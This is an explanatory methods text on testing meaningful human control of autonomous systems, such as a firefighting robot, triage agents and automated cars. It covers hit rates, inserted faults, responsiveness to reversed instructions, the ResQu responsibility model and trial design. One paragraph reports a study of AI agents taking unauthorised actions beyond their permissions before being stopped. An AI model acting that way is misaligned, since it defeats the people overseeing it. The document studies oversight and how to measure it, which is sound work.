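The overloaded operator understands the robot and their responsibility well, and their final score is 0 only because they can't use the robot in time. If a redesign raised the score for timely use to 4, the final score would rise to 3. The inexperienced operator's final score wouldn't rise until three scores had improved. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that the overloaded operator's result is easier to improve, but this assumes that one large fault is easier to fix than three small ones.

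Assessors should keep the original scores as well as the four critical scores, because the critical scores lose some information. If the critical scores are 3, 3, 0 and 0, for example, the last 0 could mean that the operator has no sense of responsibility, or it could have been carried over from the third score. All five experts wanted to keep the separate scores, and one pointed out that combining them into a single score removes information.

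### Why the operator missed

The hit rate likewise doesn't show why an operator missed an event. Suppose two operators each face ten critical events and miss four, for a hit rate of 60%. The first misses events only when several messages are waiting, answers most SAGAT questions correctly, and says afterwards, "I knew that one was mine, but I couldn't get to it." The second misses events throughout the run, including in quiet periods. This operator reads the messages and knows the temperature and the victim's location, but does not realise that sending in a crew raises a moral question.

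Verhagen and colleagues would have the robot send the overloaded operator fewer messages and give the unaware operator more training. Swapping these remedies would probably achieve little. The experts also judged unawareness less harshly than overload, since most thought it showed a low level of meaningful human control rather than a complete lack of it.

A third operator might also have a hit rate of 60% because the robot never reported the temperature in four of the rescues, or because the button for taking back decisions did not work. Training would not help an operator who lacked the information or the means to act, and counting these misses against them would be unfair. One expert said that such an operator should not be held responsible, and asked whether responsibility then passes to the designer or to nobody.

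Interviews after the run can reveal the causes of misses, but operators may not remember a particular moment, and "I was too busy" is easier to admit than "I wasn't paying attention". The assessor can check the answers against the log, which should record how many messages were waiting, whether the operator opened the relevant one and how long they had to respond. Van der Waa and colleagues also asked participants to think aloud during the task. This captures reasons before people forget them, although talking may add to the load on someone already struggling. It makes sense to record a cause for every miss, whatever the method, since the same operator can miss one decision through overload and another through inexperience.

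### Fixing the right answer in advance

To count hits and misses, someone must decide which events are critical. They should do this before the trial, because anyone who knows that a crew was injured can easily say that the event obviously called for a human decision.

One option is to classify decisions with a fixed rule, such as the formulas for moral sensitivity in the 2025 firefighting experiment. Verhagen and colleagues based these on the features that firefighters considered most important and fitted them to 1,153 data points from their survey. A rule like this can classify every decision in every run as critical or routine, including decisions that the experimenters did not foresee. But a small change in the threshold can change the classification of decisions that score near it. The rescue with 40 minutes left scored 4.47, so it is critical if the threshold is 4.2 and routine if the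 threshold is 4.5. Leaving it with the robot would count as a miss at the lower threshold and a correct rejection at the higher one. Assessors could calculate the hit rate with and without such borderline events.

The same formulas controlled the robot, so the only errors it could make by this standard came from the researchers' changes to the threshold. If the formulas ignored something important, the robot's decisions and the answer key would contain the same error, and the results would not show a miss.

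Experts can notice things that a formula misses. If several experts label the events separately, the assessor can also use their disagreements to identify events with more than one defensible answer and leave those out of the hit rate.

A third option is to check a rule's labels against those of a judge that has not seen them. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Missing Boundary*, using simulated trials of AI agents that handled tasks such as customer refunds and software releases. Their program recorded a loss of control only if the agent took an unauthorised action that changed something outside itself before anything stopped it. Thinking about a forbidden action or trying one that the system blocked did not count. A separate AI model then judged the main runs from the task, the agent's permissions, all its actions and the final state, without seeing the program's label. People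 reviewed any disagreements.

The program and the judge agreed on all 250 runs in each of two studies. This is good evidence that the program applied its rule correctly, but weaker evidence that the rule was right, since the judge worked from the same list of permissions. In one study no agent lost control, so the agreement there shows only that neither raised a false alarm. The judge was also a copy of one of the five models under test, and might overlook the same things as that model.

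Even a small rate of labelling errors can distort the hit rate when critical events are rare. Suppose a robot keeps 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrongly, and the operator has a true hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The labellers recognise all 50 critical events but also mark 2% of the 950 routine decisions as critical, which adds 19 events. The operator sensibly leaves almost all of these alone, and each one counts as a miss. The measured hit rate is

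(50 × 0.80 + 19 × 0.05) / (50 + 19) ≈ 59%

so a good operator looks mediocre. Someone who took back all 1,000 decisions would still have a hit rate of 100%. This kind of error therefore penalises operators who can tell the decisions apart and spares those who do not try.

The opposite error, overlooking critical events when labelling, can make an operator look too good. If an operator catches eight of ten critical events and the labellers miss the same two subtle ones, the measured hit rate is 100%. Inserted faults largely avoid both errors because the experimenter knows where they are.

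## How can a test tell human control from a machine that performs well by itself?

Van den Bosch and colleagues address the worry that a team may follow the guidelines by coincidence. They reply that "systematic and sustained alignment with norms" generally demonstrates control, especially when the person can also explain the decisions.

This reply addresses luck but not a competent machine. A team with an even chance of complying on each decision would comply 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. But if a robot's software already contains the guidelines, the robot can comply 20 or 2,000 times in a row while its operator is asleep. Each success is then equally probable with and without control, so by Bayes' rule no number of successes changes the odds that the operator has control. The agents in the triage experiment did run software that applied the guidelines, and the researchers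 never tested an agent without a person's input.

Their own definition of control, achieving a goal despite disturbances that would otherwise have prevented it, suggests a better test. To find out what would otherwise have happened, an experimenter has to change one thing and run the scenario again. The experimenter can remove the operator, reverse the operator's instruction, or make the machine err on purpose.

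### Removing the operator

Here the experimenter runs the same scenarios with the operator at the console and with the console disconnected, then compares the results:

operator's contribution = P(good outcome with operator) − P(good outcome without operator)

Suppose the firefighting robot follows the guidelines in 92 of 100 runs with an operator and in 91 of 100 without one. The operator seems to have added about one percentage point, so the 92% is weak evidence of human control. The comparison is more precise if both sets of runs use the same fires, victims and random events. To show what each intervention changed, a simulation can also save its state when the operator takes a decision back from the robot, then continue from that moment with and without the intervention.

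*Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, 2016) came close to such a comparison. 23 people took a simulated robot through a maze and back in three ways: steering it with a joystick, clicking on destinations and letting it drive itself, and switching freely between the two. In one part of the maze the researchers added noise to the robot's distance sensor, and in another they distracted the operator with puzzles about rotated shapes.

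| Mode | Average time | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick only | 430 seconds | 2.43 |
| Self-driving only | 484 seconds | 0.61 |
| Free switching | 414 seconds | 0.57 |

Letting operators take over saved about 70 seconds compared with self-driving alone and did not lead to more collisions. Some of this benefit must come from the noise, which made the robot struggle in a place where a person could help. In an easier maze, the operators might have added nothing. The self-driving trials also did not measure what the machine could do alone, since a person still chose its destinations and could briefly use the joystick if it got stuck.

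Disconnecting the console tests only real-time control, because it leaves in place everything people decided beforehand, such as the robot's instructions and the designers' threshold for handing over decisions. Testers can rarely remove those as well, because a robot without instructions has no task to perform.

### Reversing the instruction

Tracking requires a machine's behaviour to change with people's reasons, so an experimenter can test it by running the same scenarios under opposite instructions. Suppose the robot finds a mildly injured victim in a burning office. In half the runs the operator has instructed it to evacuate first, and in the other half to extinguish first. Everything else stays the same. Then

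responsiveness = P(evacuates first | "evacuate first") − P(evacuates first | "extinguish first")

where the vertical bar means "given the instruction". The result is 1 if the robot always does as instructed, 0 if the instruction makes no difference, and negative if the robot tends to do the opposite.

Suppose the robot evacuates first in 90 of 100 trials under the instruction to evacuate first, and in 85 of 100 under the instruction to extinguish first. Anyone who looked only at the first set would report 90% compliance. But responsiveness is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, or 5 points. The usual approximate 95% confidence interval is

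0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 100 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 0.05 ± 0.09

or about −4 to 14 points. The instruction may therefore have had no effect at all, and it is unlikely to have had a large one. The robot mostly evacuates first whatever the operator wants.

A second robot might evacuate first in 90 trials under the first instruction and in only 10 under the second. Its responsiveness would be 80 points, with an interval of about 72 to 88. An operator who asked only for evacuation could not tell the two robots apart.

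Overall compliance is also easy to misread. The first robot did as instructed in 90 + 15 = 105 of the 200 trials, or 52.5%. When both instructions are equally common,

responsiveness = 2 × compliance − 1

so a compliance rate of 50%, which may sound like partial control, means none.

The experimenter should choose the instruction for each run at random and use scenarios in which both instructions are defensible. Otherwise, the robot may have a good reason to refuse one. In some runs, the experimenter should also change the facts but keep the instruction the same, because tracking requires the robot to respond to reasons as well as orders. If the operator has told the robot to extinguish the fire first unless smoke threatens the victim, adding smoke that threatens the victim should change what the robot does.

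Reversed instructions can test the operator's real-time control if given during the fire, or prior control if given before the robot enters the building. The same method works for testing the designers' control. If they lower the robot's threshold from 5.0 to 3.5, the robot always refers the rescue that scored 4.47 to the operator, so its responsiveness to its designers for that decision is 100 points, even if the operator is asleep.

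A similar test was possible in the triage experiment. Its software built a personal agent for each participant from their answers about whom to prioritise. Running the same patients through an agent built from the opposite answers would have shown whether the answers made any difference.

### Inserting faults

Reversed instructions test whether the machine responds to the person, while inserted faults test whether the person responds to the machine. The experimenter might make the robot keep a rescue decision that it should hand over, and see whether the operator takes it back. Runs without the fault show how often the operator would have stepped in anyway. The difference has the same form as responsiveness:

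P(operator intervenes | fault) − P(operator intervenes | no fault)

The score is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. An operator who catches 80% of the faults and takes back 5% of the routine decisions scores 75 points. An operator who takes back every decision scores 0, because the hit rate and the false alarm rate are both 100%.

A high score shows that the operator can notice an error and react in time, which real-time control requires, but it doesn't show that the reaction has any effect. If the override button is broken, an alert operator may press it at every fault without changing what the robot does. The experimenter therefore also has to record what happens after the operator intervenes. The operator must also be able to detect the fault from the information on the screen, or the trial will test the display rather than the operator.

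Organisations can use the same method outside the laboratory. *Human review*, guidance on automated decisions from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information to check whether human reviewers disagree with the AI. Another ICO document, *meaningful human involvement*, describes a hiring process that could use such a check. A manager weighs up a successful candidate's score, profile and responses, but may reject another with a click because an automated process scored them low.

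Suppose the employer tests this manager by giving weak applications high scores. The manager reads high-scoring applications carefully and will probably catch the errors. Giving strong applications low scores would be a harder and more important test, because nobody reads those applications closely. The experimenter should therefore introduce faults in both directions and report the results for each separately. The frequency and order of the faults also matter, since operators who meet many faults will start to expect them.

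No single comparison is enough. An obedient robot whose operator is asleep would do very well when its instructions are reversed before the run, but it would fail when faults are inserted. An operator who catches every fault may still be supervising a robot that ignores its initial instructions.

### The responsibility quantification model

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, take a different approach in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They estimate the share of a decision that comes from the human alone. Their model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory:

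H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

where Z is the action finally taken and p(z) is the probability of each possible action. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain event has an entropy of 0. If Y is the machine's recommendation, then

human responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows the recommendation. Douer and Meyer attribute this uncertainty to the human. The score is 0 if the recommendation completely determines the action and 1 if the two are independent. In the general formula, the numerator is the uncertainty that remains given everything the machine measured and calculated, as well as its final recommendation.

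Suppose a robot recommends sending in a crew half the time and holding it back the other half, and the operator follows each recommendation in 90% of cases. The crew then goes in half the time, so H(Z) = 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is

H(Z | Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

and the operator's responsibility is 47%. For an operator who follows 99% of the recommendations, it is 8%. The score is therefore much higher than the share of recommendations the operator overrules.

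A high score does not mean that the operator overruled the right recommendations. An operator who overrules one in ten at random also gets 47%, but one who always does the opposite of what the robot recommends gets 0, because the recommendation then predicts the action perfectly.

Douer and Meyer also calculated how much responsibility a rational operator should take. In their example, a weapon has to distinguish targets from harmless objects, and an operator with some independent information makes the final decision. If the machine's accuracy, measured as d′, is more than twice the operator's, the operator's responsibility falls below 20%, and at more than three times it is close to zero. The result is the same whether the weapon waits for approval or fires unless the operator aborts, because the model ignores time pressure. A rational operator should also rely less on an accurate machine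 if its designers judge the seriousness of errors very differently from the operator.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested these predictions on students who played quality inspectors. To judge whether an item was defective, the students used the length of a rectangle and a red or green light from an automatic classifier. Each student did 100 trials with each of two classifiers. The experimenters controlled the students' accuracy by changing how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped.

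The first experiment had 60 students and the second had 30. In the second, one classifier used the same error weights as the students. The other was overcautious and caught 99.6% of defects but flagged 65% of good items. The researchers calculated measured responsibility from the students' actions and assessed perceived responsibility with three questions on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Student's d′ | Classifier's d′ | Theoretical | Measured | Perceived |
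|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| First | 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| First | 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| First | 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Second | 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Second | 1.0 | 2.3 (overcautious) | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across these six averages, the correlation was 0.98 between theoretical and measured responsibility, and 0.94 between measured and perceived responsibility. The model therefore ranks the conditions well, but the amounts it predicts can be far from the measured ones. Students with poor information and an accurate classifier should have contributed 12% but actually contributed 46% and 43%. Together with the classifier they reached a d′ of only 2.0, while the classifier alone had 2.3. They would have done better to follow the light every time, but a regulator who set a minimum responsibility score would reward them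 for departing from it.

The students' sense of responsibility also depended more on how good they thought the classifier was than on how much they had contributed. Their ratings followed the measured values closely on average, but might not do so with a machine whose quality people misjudge.

The ResQu score is an average over many decisions, and it assumes that the person and the machine behave in the same way throughout. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) later proposed measures for past events, two of which apply to a single interaction. The original score also attributes to the human any variation that the machine's variables don't explain, so randomness in how the machine carries out an action would raise the operator's score.

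*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) measures what share of the information in an AI-assisted text comes from the human's input. A similar ratio is less than 1% for the robot that evacuated first in 90 and 85 of 100 trials, and 53% for the robot with 90 and 10. This agrees with the responsiveness scores and does not count the robot's own randomness as the operator's contribution.

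### Obeying a bad instruction

A robot with a responsiveness of 100 points would also obey an order to abandon a victim for no reason. A robot that refused would score lower, although most people would think better of it.

Such a refusal may even be a form of tracking. Santoni de Sio and colleagues arrange the people who influence a system by how close their reasons are to its behaviour, from immediate intentions to broad goals that are more distant in time and place. A robot that refuses its operator may be following the fire brigade's rules. An experimenter can check this by changing the relevant rule in the simulation and seeing whether the robot still refuses. If it does, the refusal probably comes from something other than that rule.

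It therefore makes sense to calculate responsiveness only from instructions the operator is entitled to give, and to count obedience to forbidden instructions separately, as a failure. Someone still has to decide which instructions are forbidden.

### Operators who rightly never intervene

If a machine is good enough, a sensible operator may never overrule it. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes such a case in an Israeli dairy. A sensor alerts the control room when one of 30 milk containers is empty, and the operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. Each month, about one alert is false and roughly 3,900 are true. Flushing a container that still holds milk costs about 5,040 shekels, while checking an empty one costs about 750 in lost production.

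Operators thought they could tell from memory, with 90% accuracy, whether a container was empty. But even when an operator believes a container is full, the alert is right 99.8% of the time. Checking then has an expected cost of about 748 shekels, and flushing about 11. The operator should therefore always flush, and the ResQu score is zero.

The researchers asked five employees about an operator who had followed a false alert and ruined some 2,000 litres of milk. One of the five, a control-room operator, assigned little responsibility for the loss. The shift supervisor held the operator who had followed the alert fully responsible, and the other three broadly agreed.

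The score of zero seems right for real-time control in the dairy, since the operator should press the button whatever they believe. But someone who watches a nearly perfect robot, ready to stop it at the first mistake, would also score zero over a month without mistakes. Removing either person would have changed nothing in that month. A tester can distinguish the two by inserting a fault, because the robot's supervisor would stop it, while the dairy operator would flush the milk.

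The dairy may still be under human control through its managers. If they reversed their instruction and told operators to check any container filled within the past hour, and the operators did so, this would show prior control that the operator's ResQu score does not measure.

### Influence without understanding

Suppose a visitor to the fire station finds an unlabelled switch and flips it back and forth. In one position the robot evacuates first, and in the other it extinguishes first. The robot's responsiveness to the switch is 100 points, but tracing fails because the visitor doesn't know what the switch does.

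Suryana reached a similar conclusion in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), which included driving-simulator experiments. Records of behaviour could capture some aspects of tracking, but tracing "cannot be inferred from behaviour alone". Understanding also matters when people assign blame for harm, so *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers both what each party knew and how their action changed the probability of a bad outcome.

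Catching inserted faults is some evidence of understanding, because it is hard to catch many different errors without knowing what the machine should be doing. But operators can also learn shortcuts. If every inserted fault comes with an unusually short message, an operator may learn to react to short messages, much as the image classifier learned to recognise wolves by the snow. That operator would score well on the test but miss a real fault that came with a long message.

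## Which situations, people and order should the trials cover?

Testers have to vary the trials to expose shortcuts, such as reacting only to short messages. They can work out what to vary by listing the conditions in which people may use the system.

### Conditions of use

Some systems need trials in only a few kinds of situations. Van Diggelen and colleagues mention Goalkeeper, a naval gun that can fire at incoming missiles without a human order. Crews use this mode only in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does little harm. The trials don't need to cover a crowded harbour unless someone proposes to use it there. A firefighting robot may have to enter almost any building, so its trials need to cover many more situations.

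Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend drawing up scenarios with people who know the work, and asking who makes the moral decisions, when, with what information and under what time pressure. The scenarios should include cases where everything goes as expected and "what-if" cases where something goes wrong. The next step is to find the points in each scenario where values conflict, because these are good places for critical events. For example, when a robot decides whether to search a house for terrorists, the residents' privacy conflicts with the neighbourhood's safety.

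One study's scenario has soldiers and dog-shaped robots searching for victims after an explosion in a block of flats. It includes five situations: the robot works in sight of the soldiers, works out of sight, searches a house partly by itself, helps to sort the injured, or loses its network connection. Most of these change how hard the robot is to control, which is more useful than changing the setting.

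For the firefighting robot, four kinds of difficulty seem most important:

- time pressure, when several messages are waiting or the building is close to collapse
- ambiguity, when smoke hides how badly a victim is injured
- high stakes, when a decision could cost a firefighter's life
- lost communication, when the video or the messages stop for part of the run

What the operator is doing beforehand matters too. In driving experiments, people who were holding a device took 1.3 seconds longer on average to take over from the automation.

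Testers can use stratified sampling, which means sorting the possible scenarios into groups by difficulty and drawing several at random from each group. If radio contact fails in 1% of fires, a sample of 100 fires drawn without regard to difficulty has a 37% chance of including no such failure. With stratified sampling, testers can make sure the trials include ten by drawing ten scenarios from a lost-contact group. Each group needs several scenarios because any single building may be unusually easy or hard.

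The groups also keep different kinds of results separate. Drivers with plenty of time before a collision respond 1.35 seconds later on average than drivers with little time, probably because they look around first. Someone who pooled the two sets of results might mistake this sensible caution for poor control.

### Random, factorial and adversarial selection

Testers might draw fires at random from a brigade's records, so that common kinds come up often and rare kinds seldom. The resulting hit rate is an estimate for fires like those in the records, but a poor guide to rare conditions and to buildings or tactics not yet in them.

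In a factorial design, testers try every combination of the conditions' values. Three speeds of smoke, two temperatures, a known or unknown source of the fire, and working or lost contact make 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 scenarios. The other conditions are the same on average whether contact is working or lost, so a difference in hit rate between those two cases is evidence that losing contact caused it.

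In a German driving simulator experiment, each of 72 drivers took over from an automated car three times, with 0, 10 and 20 other vehicles per kilometre on the road. They began to brake or steer after an average of 2.57, 3.42 and 3.51 seconds, respectively. Traffic delayed them by almost a second, and the first ten vehicles per kilometre accounted for nearly all of the delay. But the overall average of 3.17 seconds is not a reliable estimate for real motorways, because traffic there does not divide equally into these three densities.

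Factorial designs also grow quickly. Adding six conditions with two values each would turn the 24 scenarios into 1,536. Testers can run a carefully chosen fraction of them, but then they can't detect some of the effects that arise only when conditions combine.

Adversarial selection means searching for scenarios in which the operator or the robot fails. A tester or a search program changes a scenario step by step until something goes wrong. A failure found this way gives the designers something to fix, but doesn't show how often operators fail in real fires. If an operator misses 30 of 40 faults in such scenarios, this may only mean the tester was good at finding hard scenarios. A long search that finds no failures is reassuring to the extent that it was thorough.

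It makes sense to search adversarially first, add any new difficulty to the list, and then sample from the groups to estimate hit rates. That estimate should exclude the scenarios from the search.

### Making rare faults common

Suppose the robot keeps ten decisions in each 15-minute run, and wrongly keeps one in every 100. A critical event then occurs about once in ten runs, so collecting 200 would take about 2,000 runs, or 500 hours. Inserting one fault per run would reduce this to 50 hours.

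Inserting faults makes more runs end badly, but testers can correct for this by weighting the results to match how often faults really occur. It also seems to change how operators behave, which is much harder to correct for, as people seem to catch faults more reliably when faults are common. In an experiment with a simulated moon landing, some participants experienced failures at a rate of 25% and others at a rate of 75%. The second group was more likely to identify and diagnose failures correctly, while the level of automation made no significant difference. Even 25% is far higher than anyone would accept from a machine in service, so operators of a real robot may do worse than either group.

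In another experiment, by contrast, 96 participants detected failures about equally well on three automated displays that were right 70%, 85% and 95% of the time. But each person supervised all three at once and may have formed a single opinion of the whole system, which is how the researchers interpret the result. The result is therefore weak evidence that people would stay alert if the whole system became more reliable.

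The same participants overlooked the machine's omissions about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and they did worse under a high workload. A robot that fails to hand over a sensitive decision has made an omission, so testers most need to insert faults of this type. In a related result from flight simulators in the 1960s, pilots on their final approach missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot went dead, but only 5 of 216 in which it drifted steadily off. Testers should therefore keep a separate hit rate for each type of fault.

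Attention also declines with time. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, participants watched for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive in an automated car. They detected far fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on. A fault five minutes after the start tests a fresh operator, so some faults should come late in a session.

### The first fault and the eighth

In experiments that compared drivers' first and second take-overs from an automated car, drivers responded about one second faster the second time, on average. That is a large change, since the average response time in 129 take-over experiments was 2.72 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres in one second. Drivers who could anticipate when they would have to take over also responded about half a second faster, although few experiments tested this.

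These averages leave out some of the most important cases, because someone who never responds has no response time. In the traffic experiment, a 79-year-old missed a request to take over, and the researchers excluded this driver from the analysis of take-over performance. That may be reasonable in a study of speed, but a test of control has to count the miss as a result.

Repetition can make people less attentive as well as faster. *Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur* followed 30 drivers through six simulator sessions with a car that could drive itself on motorways. As they got used to the car, they felt less need to monitor it, looked at the road less and spent more time on other activities, especially ones that occupied both hands. This kind of automation does not require drivers to watch the road, so they were not necessarily being careless. But someone supervising a firefighting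 robot would miss things if they developed the same habit.

Not every experiment finds a change over repeated requests. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* reports that drivers on public roads looked at the road about as much around later requests as around the first of four. The drivers differed greatly, and some looked away for most of the automated drive. All four requests came within a day, and looking at the road does not show that a driver would respond in time.

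Operators probably learn to expect faults when faults are frequent, and to relax after a long series of flawless runs. The first unexpected fault tests whether an operator is still checking a robot that has seemed reliable. By the eighth, the operator knows that the testers insert faults, what the faults look like and how to correct them. Catching that fault shows that the operator can catch one they expect, which is useful to know but is a different ability.

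Suppose operators catch 45% of first faults and 85% of the next seven. They catch 80% overall, and anyone who saw only that figure would expect too much of them in a real fire, where the robot may have worked perfectly for months. Testers should therefore analyse first faults separately. This requires many operators, because each provides only one first fault.

### Practice, order and fault-free trials

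Operators need some practice before the trials, or their early misses may only show that they could not find the button. A trainer can ask them to take back particular decisions, which teaches them to use the button without revealing what a fault looks like. Practising with a real fault would make the first fault in the trials less surprising. In the traffic experiment, the test drive ended with a request to take over, so the first request that the researchers analysed was each driver's second. If the fire brigade intends to train its operators with simulated faults, however, they should have that training before the trials, and the surprise should be a kind of fault they have not practised.

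The triage experiment shows how order can affect a comparison. Participants practised using the screen but not making triage decisions. They then all did a session without an AI agent, followed by three sessions with different kinds of agent in random order. The random order makes comparisons between the three agents fair. But any improvement over the session without an agent could be partly due to practice, because that session always came first.

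Testers can randomise the order of scenarios separately for each operator, as *FireGround* (2026) did in a set of simulated firefighting tasks. With few operators, chance may still put one scenario early too often. A Latin square prevents this by placing each scenario once in every position:

| Operator | 1st trial | 2nd trial | 3rd trial | 4th trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
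| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

In this particular square, each scenario also comes directly after each of the others exactly once. If scenario A leaves people tired, the tiredness affects B, C and D equally. Operators still learn as they go, but no scenario benefits from this more than another. In their driving study, George and colleagues used a Latin square to vary where the hazard appeared, although every automated drive contained a hazard.

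To keep faults unexpected, testers should insert them in only a minority of trials and in no pattern an operator could notice. Balancing the order of trials does not achieve this. Testers can avoid lying to operators by telling them that the robot sometimes makes mistakes, as they would be told in service, and explaining the inserted faults afterwards.

### When to repeat a scenario exactly

Exact repetition is best when testers want to see the effect of changing one thing. They can run the robot through the same fire under opposite instructions, or give the same fire to two groups of operators with different displays. If the robot is deterministic and nothing in the simulation is random, repeating a run unchanged adds no information.

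An operator who meets the same fire twice may remember where the victim is. Testers should change the building, the victim and the wording of the messages for each new trial, while keeping the features that determine the right answer. An operator who succeeds across several versions has probably learned to recognise this kind of decision.

*PADA-AD Test* describes a standard test from driving research that combines repetition and variation. The simulated car drives itself at 100 km/h along a three-lane motorway while the driver sees only a black screen. The picture then returns with a request to take over, and an obstacle appears in the middle lane. This part stays the same so that drivers can be compared. The testers vary the speed and position of the cars in the other lanes, so the driver must work out which lane is safe.

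### Choosing the operators

Verhagen and colleagues recommend simulating representative tasks, and the operators should be representative too. In the 2025 firefighting experiment, the researchers recruited participants from their university and personal contacts, and 68 of the 72 were under 35. The triage experiment excluded anyone who worked in or studied medicine, to keep the group uniform. Such samples can be good enough for comparing two designs but are a weak basis for estimating how often real firefighters or doctors would catch a machine's errors.

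Age may matter less than expected, since driving experiments that compared age groups found no clear difference in take-over times. Experience probably matters more for the firefighting robot, because operators must recognise which decisions are sensitive. A good sample would include new and experienced firefighters from different stations and shifts.

The trials should also include many people. Suppose half of all operators catch 90% of faults and the other half catch 50%, for an average of 70%. If testers give 200 faults to one operator, the result will be close to 90% or close to 50%, and more runs by that person won't bring it closer to 70%. If they split the 200 faults among 50 operators, their estimate will typically be within about four points of 70%, because it averages over the differences between people.

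In *FireGround*, three people each controlled a robot alone in six scenarios. The 18 trials can show whether some scenarios were harder than others for those three people, but they provide little evidence about how people in general would perform.

### A plan for the firefighting robot

Suppose a fire brigade wants to know how reliably its operators take back sensitive decisions that the robot has wrongly kept. The plan below is an illustration, and a brigade that needed more precise results would have to enlarge it.

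The testers first spend a few days on an adversarial search with experienced operators, who then take no further part. For the main test they recruit 48 other firefighters who would supervise the robot in service. They prepare eight types of scenario by combining four conditions (ordinary work, time pressure, ambiguous information and a temporary loss of contact) with two levels of stakes. In the lower-stakes version, the sensitive decision is whether to extinguish or evacuate first when a victim is mildly injured, the smoke is spreading fast and nobody has found the source of the fire. In the higher-stakes version, it is whether to send a crew to a critically injured victim with 20 minutes left and the temperature above the safety limit.

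With three victims in the building, the robot's formulas give these decisions scores of 4.86 and 5.47. Both scores are above 4.2, so a human should make the decisions. Only what the operator can see is ambiguous, and experts must still agree beforehand that a human should make the decision. In the lost-contact scenarios, contact returns early enough for the operator to act, because otherwise a miss would not be evidence about the operator.

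Each type has six different buildings, which makes 48 in all. No operator sees the same building twice.

| | Per operator | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 16 | 768 |
| Trials without an inserted fault | 12 | 576 |
| Trials with one inserted fault | 4 | 192 |
| First faults | 1 | 48 |
| Later faults | 3 | 144 |

Each operator does two practice runs without faults, then eight trials on one day and eight on another. A trial lasts up to 15 minutes, so the main trials take at most four hours per person. Operators take a break after every fourth trial, so some faults come when they have been at the screen for most of an hour. If the robot keeps about ten decisions per trial, each operator sees about 160, of which four are wrong. This 2.5% error rate is probably higher than in service, but low enough that operators cannot just wait for the next fault.

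On the first day, an eight-by-eight Latin square sets the order of the scenario types. Six operators share each row of the square. One of them meets their first fault in the third trial, another in the fourth, and so on up to the eighth, so everyone sees the robot work properly at least twice before it fails. Across all operators, each scenario type has six first faults, one in each of trials three to eight, so first faults don't come earlier in some types than in others.

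On the second day, the order changes and each operator meets one fault in each of the three conditions that their first fault did not cover. Each of the four conditions then has 48 faults, 12 of them first faults. The testers divide these equally between the two levels of stakes.

They report the hit rate for the 48 first faults separately from the rate for the 144 later ones. If operators catch 26 of the first faults (54%) and 115 of the later ones (80%), the lower figure is the better guide to how often they would catch a fault in a robot that has rarely failed. By the second day operators have had more practice, expect faults and meet them more often, and the plan has no way to separate these effects. Twelve first faults per condition are also too few to say with much confidence which condition is hardest when a fault is unexpected.

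Testing how the robot responds to instructions requires no operators. The testers can run each of the 48 buildings once under "evacuate first" and once under "extinguish first", which adds 96 automatic runs. But a brigade that could find only 24 operators could observe only 24 first encounters with a fault, however many extra trials those operators did.

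## How many trials are needed?

The number of trials depends on what the testers want to claim. A handful can show that operators catch some faults. Showing that they catch 99% of faults takes about 300 faults, and detecting a difference between two similar robots can take more than a thousand for each robot. The calculations below assume that faults are independent and equally likely to be caught. This is roughly true of the first fault each operator meets, because each involves a different person, but not of several faults met by the same operator.

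### Intervals for a hit rate

Under these assumptions, the number of hits follows a binomial distribution. If the true hit rate is p, the probability of exactly k hits in n critical events is

P(k hits) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With a true hit rate of 80% and ten critical events, there is a 30% chance of exactly eight hits, an 11% chance of ten and a 12% chance of six or fewer.

Testers have the reverse problem, since they know the number of hits, k, and want the hit rate. The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval (1934) contains all the hit rates that the result does not rule out. Its lower limit is the hit rate at which k or more hits would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the hit rate at which k or fewer hits would have that probability. If testers repeated the whole experiment many times, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true hit rate.

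With a single critical event, the probability of a hit is p. After one hit, the lower limit is therefore 2.5%, and the upper limit is 100% because a perfect operator would also have scored a hit. After one miss, the interval runs from 0% to 97.5%.

| Hits | Critical events | Observed hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% to 97.5% |
| 8 | 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
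| 80 | 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 800 | 1,000 | 80% | 77% to 82% |
| 26 | 48 | 54% | 39% to 69% |

Ten times as many events make the interval only about a third as wide. The last row shows the invented result for first faults in the fire brigade's plan. After recruiting 48 firefighters, the brigade still could not tell whether operators catch more or fewer than half of the faults they don't expect.

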